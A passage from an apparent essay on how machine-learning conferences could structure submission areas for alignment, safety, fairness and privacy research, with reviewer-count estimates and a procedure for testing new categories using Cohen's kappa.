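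Isolation is a concern in this field. Stanford HAI (2024) describes the Alignment Forum, a website that limits contributions to people its moderators consider experts, as a substitute for an AI safety journal. A separate track could help researchers who publish there reach a wider audience, but it would narrow the audience for those who already publish at ICLR.

A track also concentrates influence. Dylan Hadfield-Menell co-chaired AAAI's alignment track for both 2026 and 2027, and he is a senior editor of the Alignment Journal. An author whose approach he finds unconvincing therefore has fewer independent venues to submit to. The overlap is not improper, and experienced people are in short supply.

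ICLR could divide its current area into three under a shared heading: alignment and safety; fairness and societal effects; and privacy, security and watermarks. If a third of the 1,512 papers went to the first area, it would have about 504 papers and 42 ACs, enough to work around some conflicts of interest. The tag would cover the interpretability and reinforcement learning papers that belong in other areas. A conference with a tenth as many papers should probably keep one broad area and add only the tag. A separate track makes sense mainly if the organisers want different criteria, because a tag can make papers easier to find with much less disruption.

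### Keeping alignment with fairness and privacy

Researchers have published very little on whether these subjects should share a submission category. They have written more about whether the fields should work together, often in short workshop descriptions.

Most of those descriptions favour closer contact between research communities. One ICML workshop aimed to bring together people from fairness, ethics, security and privacy. According to its description, most work studied such issues separately and the connections were "less well-understood". *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning*, a NeurIPS workshop (Zhang, Li and colleagues), also aimed to bring these communities together. Neither description mentions alignment, so they are more direct support for combining the other subjects than for including alignment.

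More recently, Tang, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) organised an ICLR workshop on the overlap between alignment and fairness, *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems*. For example, if a model is trained on human ratings and most raters share one culture, it may learn that culture's preferences and treat other people's as mistakes. A fairness researcher might notice this before an alignment researcher did. In AAAI's 2026 alignment track, Ali, Zhao and colleagues reported that building plural values into language models involves trade-offs in safety and inclusivity, and a paper like theirs needs reviewers from both fields.

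Papers that address both safety and ethics seem to be a minority. In Roytburg and Miller's keyword search, fewer than a tenth of the papers matched terms for both. Supporters of a shared category could reply that this separation is the problem and that splitting the category would make it worse.

The case for separate categories is mostly implicit in how organisers set up their venues. The Alignment Journal says its editors' expertise influences its choice of topics, a practical reason that doesn't imply ethics is unrelated to alignment. AAAI has a main-track section on the philosophy and ethics of AI and a special track on social impact, both separate from alignment. At ICML in 2026, organisers of a workshop on technical AI governance complained that their field lacked "a consistent, dedicated venue". Another workshop there contrasted the safety community, which often studies what an individual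 model can do, with communities that study AI's effects on society.

Separate submission areas seem better for most papers because their reviewers need to know one subject well. Workshops can still bring the fields into contact, for example by introducing privacy researchers to alignment without asking them to judge an experiment on deception. For papers that span two areas, the conference could let authors name a second area and take one reviewer from each.

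### Testing a new category before adopting it

A conference can test a new category on last year's papers without affecting any author's chances. The organisers should decide in advance what results would make them drop or revise the category.

1. **Relabel last year's papers.** Two people independently sort a random sample of 300 papers from the old safety area, using only the descriptions that authors would see. They shouldn't know the decisions. If a third of the papers turn out to be about alignment and safety, the 95% interval is about five points either side. A language model can screen the other areas for safety papers, with people checking its choices.

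2. **Count the available reviewers.** At ICLR, papers receive and reviewers write about four reviews each, so an area needs roughly as many reviewers as papers. An area with 504 papers therefore needs about 504 qualified people, plus some spare for conflicts of interest. "Qualified" might mean having two recent papers on the subject. The organisers should count each person in only one area, because someone who knows both deception and language models can't fill two places at once.

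3. **Check whether the labellers agree.** The percentage of matching labels can be misleading. If two people each put 2% of papers under deception at random, they agree about 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose each labeller puts 65 of 200 papers under safety, and they agree on 50 of those and on 120 papers that don't belong there. Then pₒ = 170/200 = 0.85, pₑ = 0.325² + 0.675² ≈ 0.561, and κ ≈ 0.66. Many researchers would call that reasonable agreement, but the 30 disputed papers deserve a close look. If most of them are about jailbreaks, the form should say whether jailbreaks belong under safety or security. The organisers can then revise the descriptions and try again with new labellers and a fresh sample.

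4. **Publish the results by area.** The conference should report submissions, withdrawals, desk rejections, acceptances and reviewer numbers for the same year under both the old and the new categories. Readers could then tell growth in safety research from a change in the form. NeurIPS could do this without revealing any rejected paper, since it would only need to release totals.

If the test shows that a subject has too few reviewers, the organisers can start with a tag and count the papers that use it for a year or two before giving the subject its own area.
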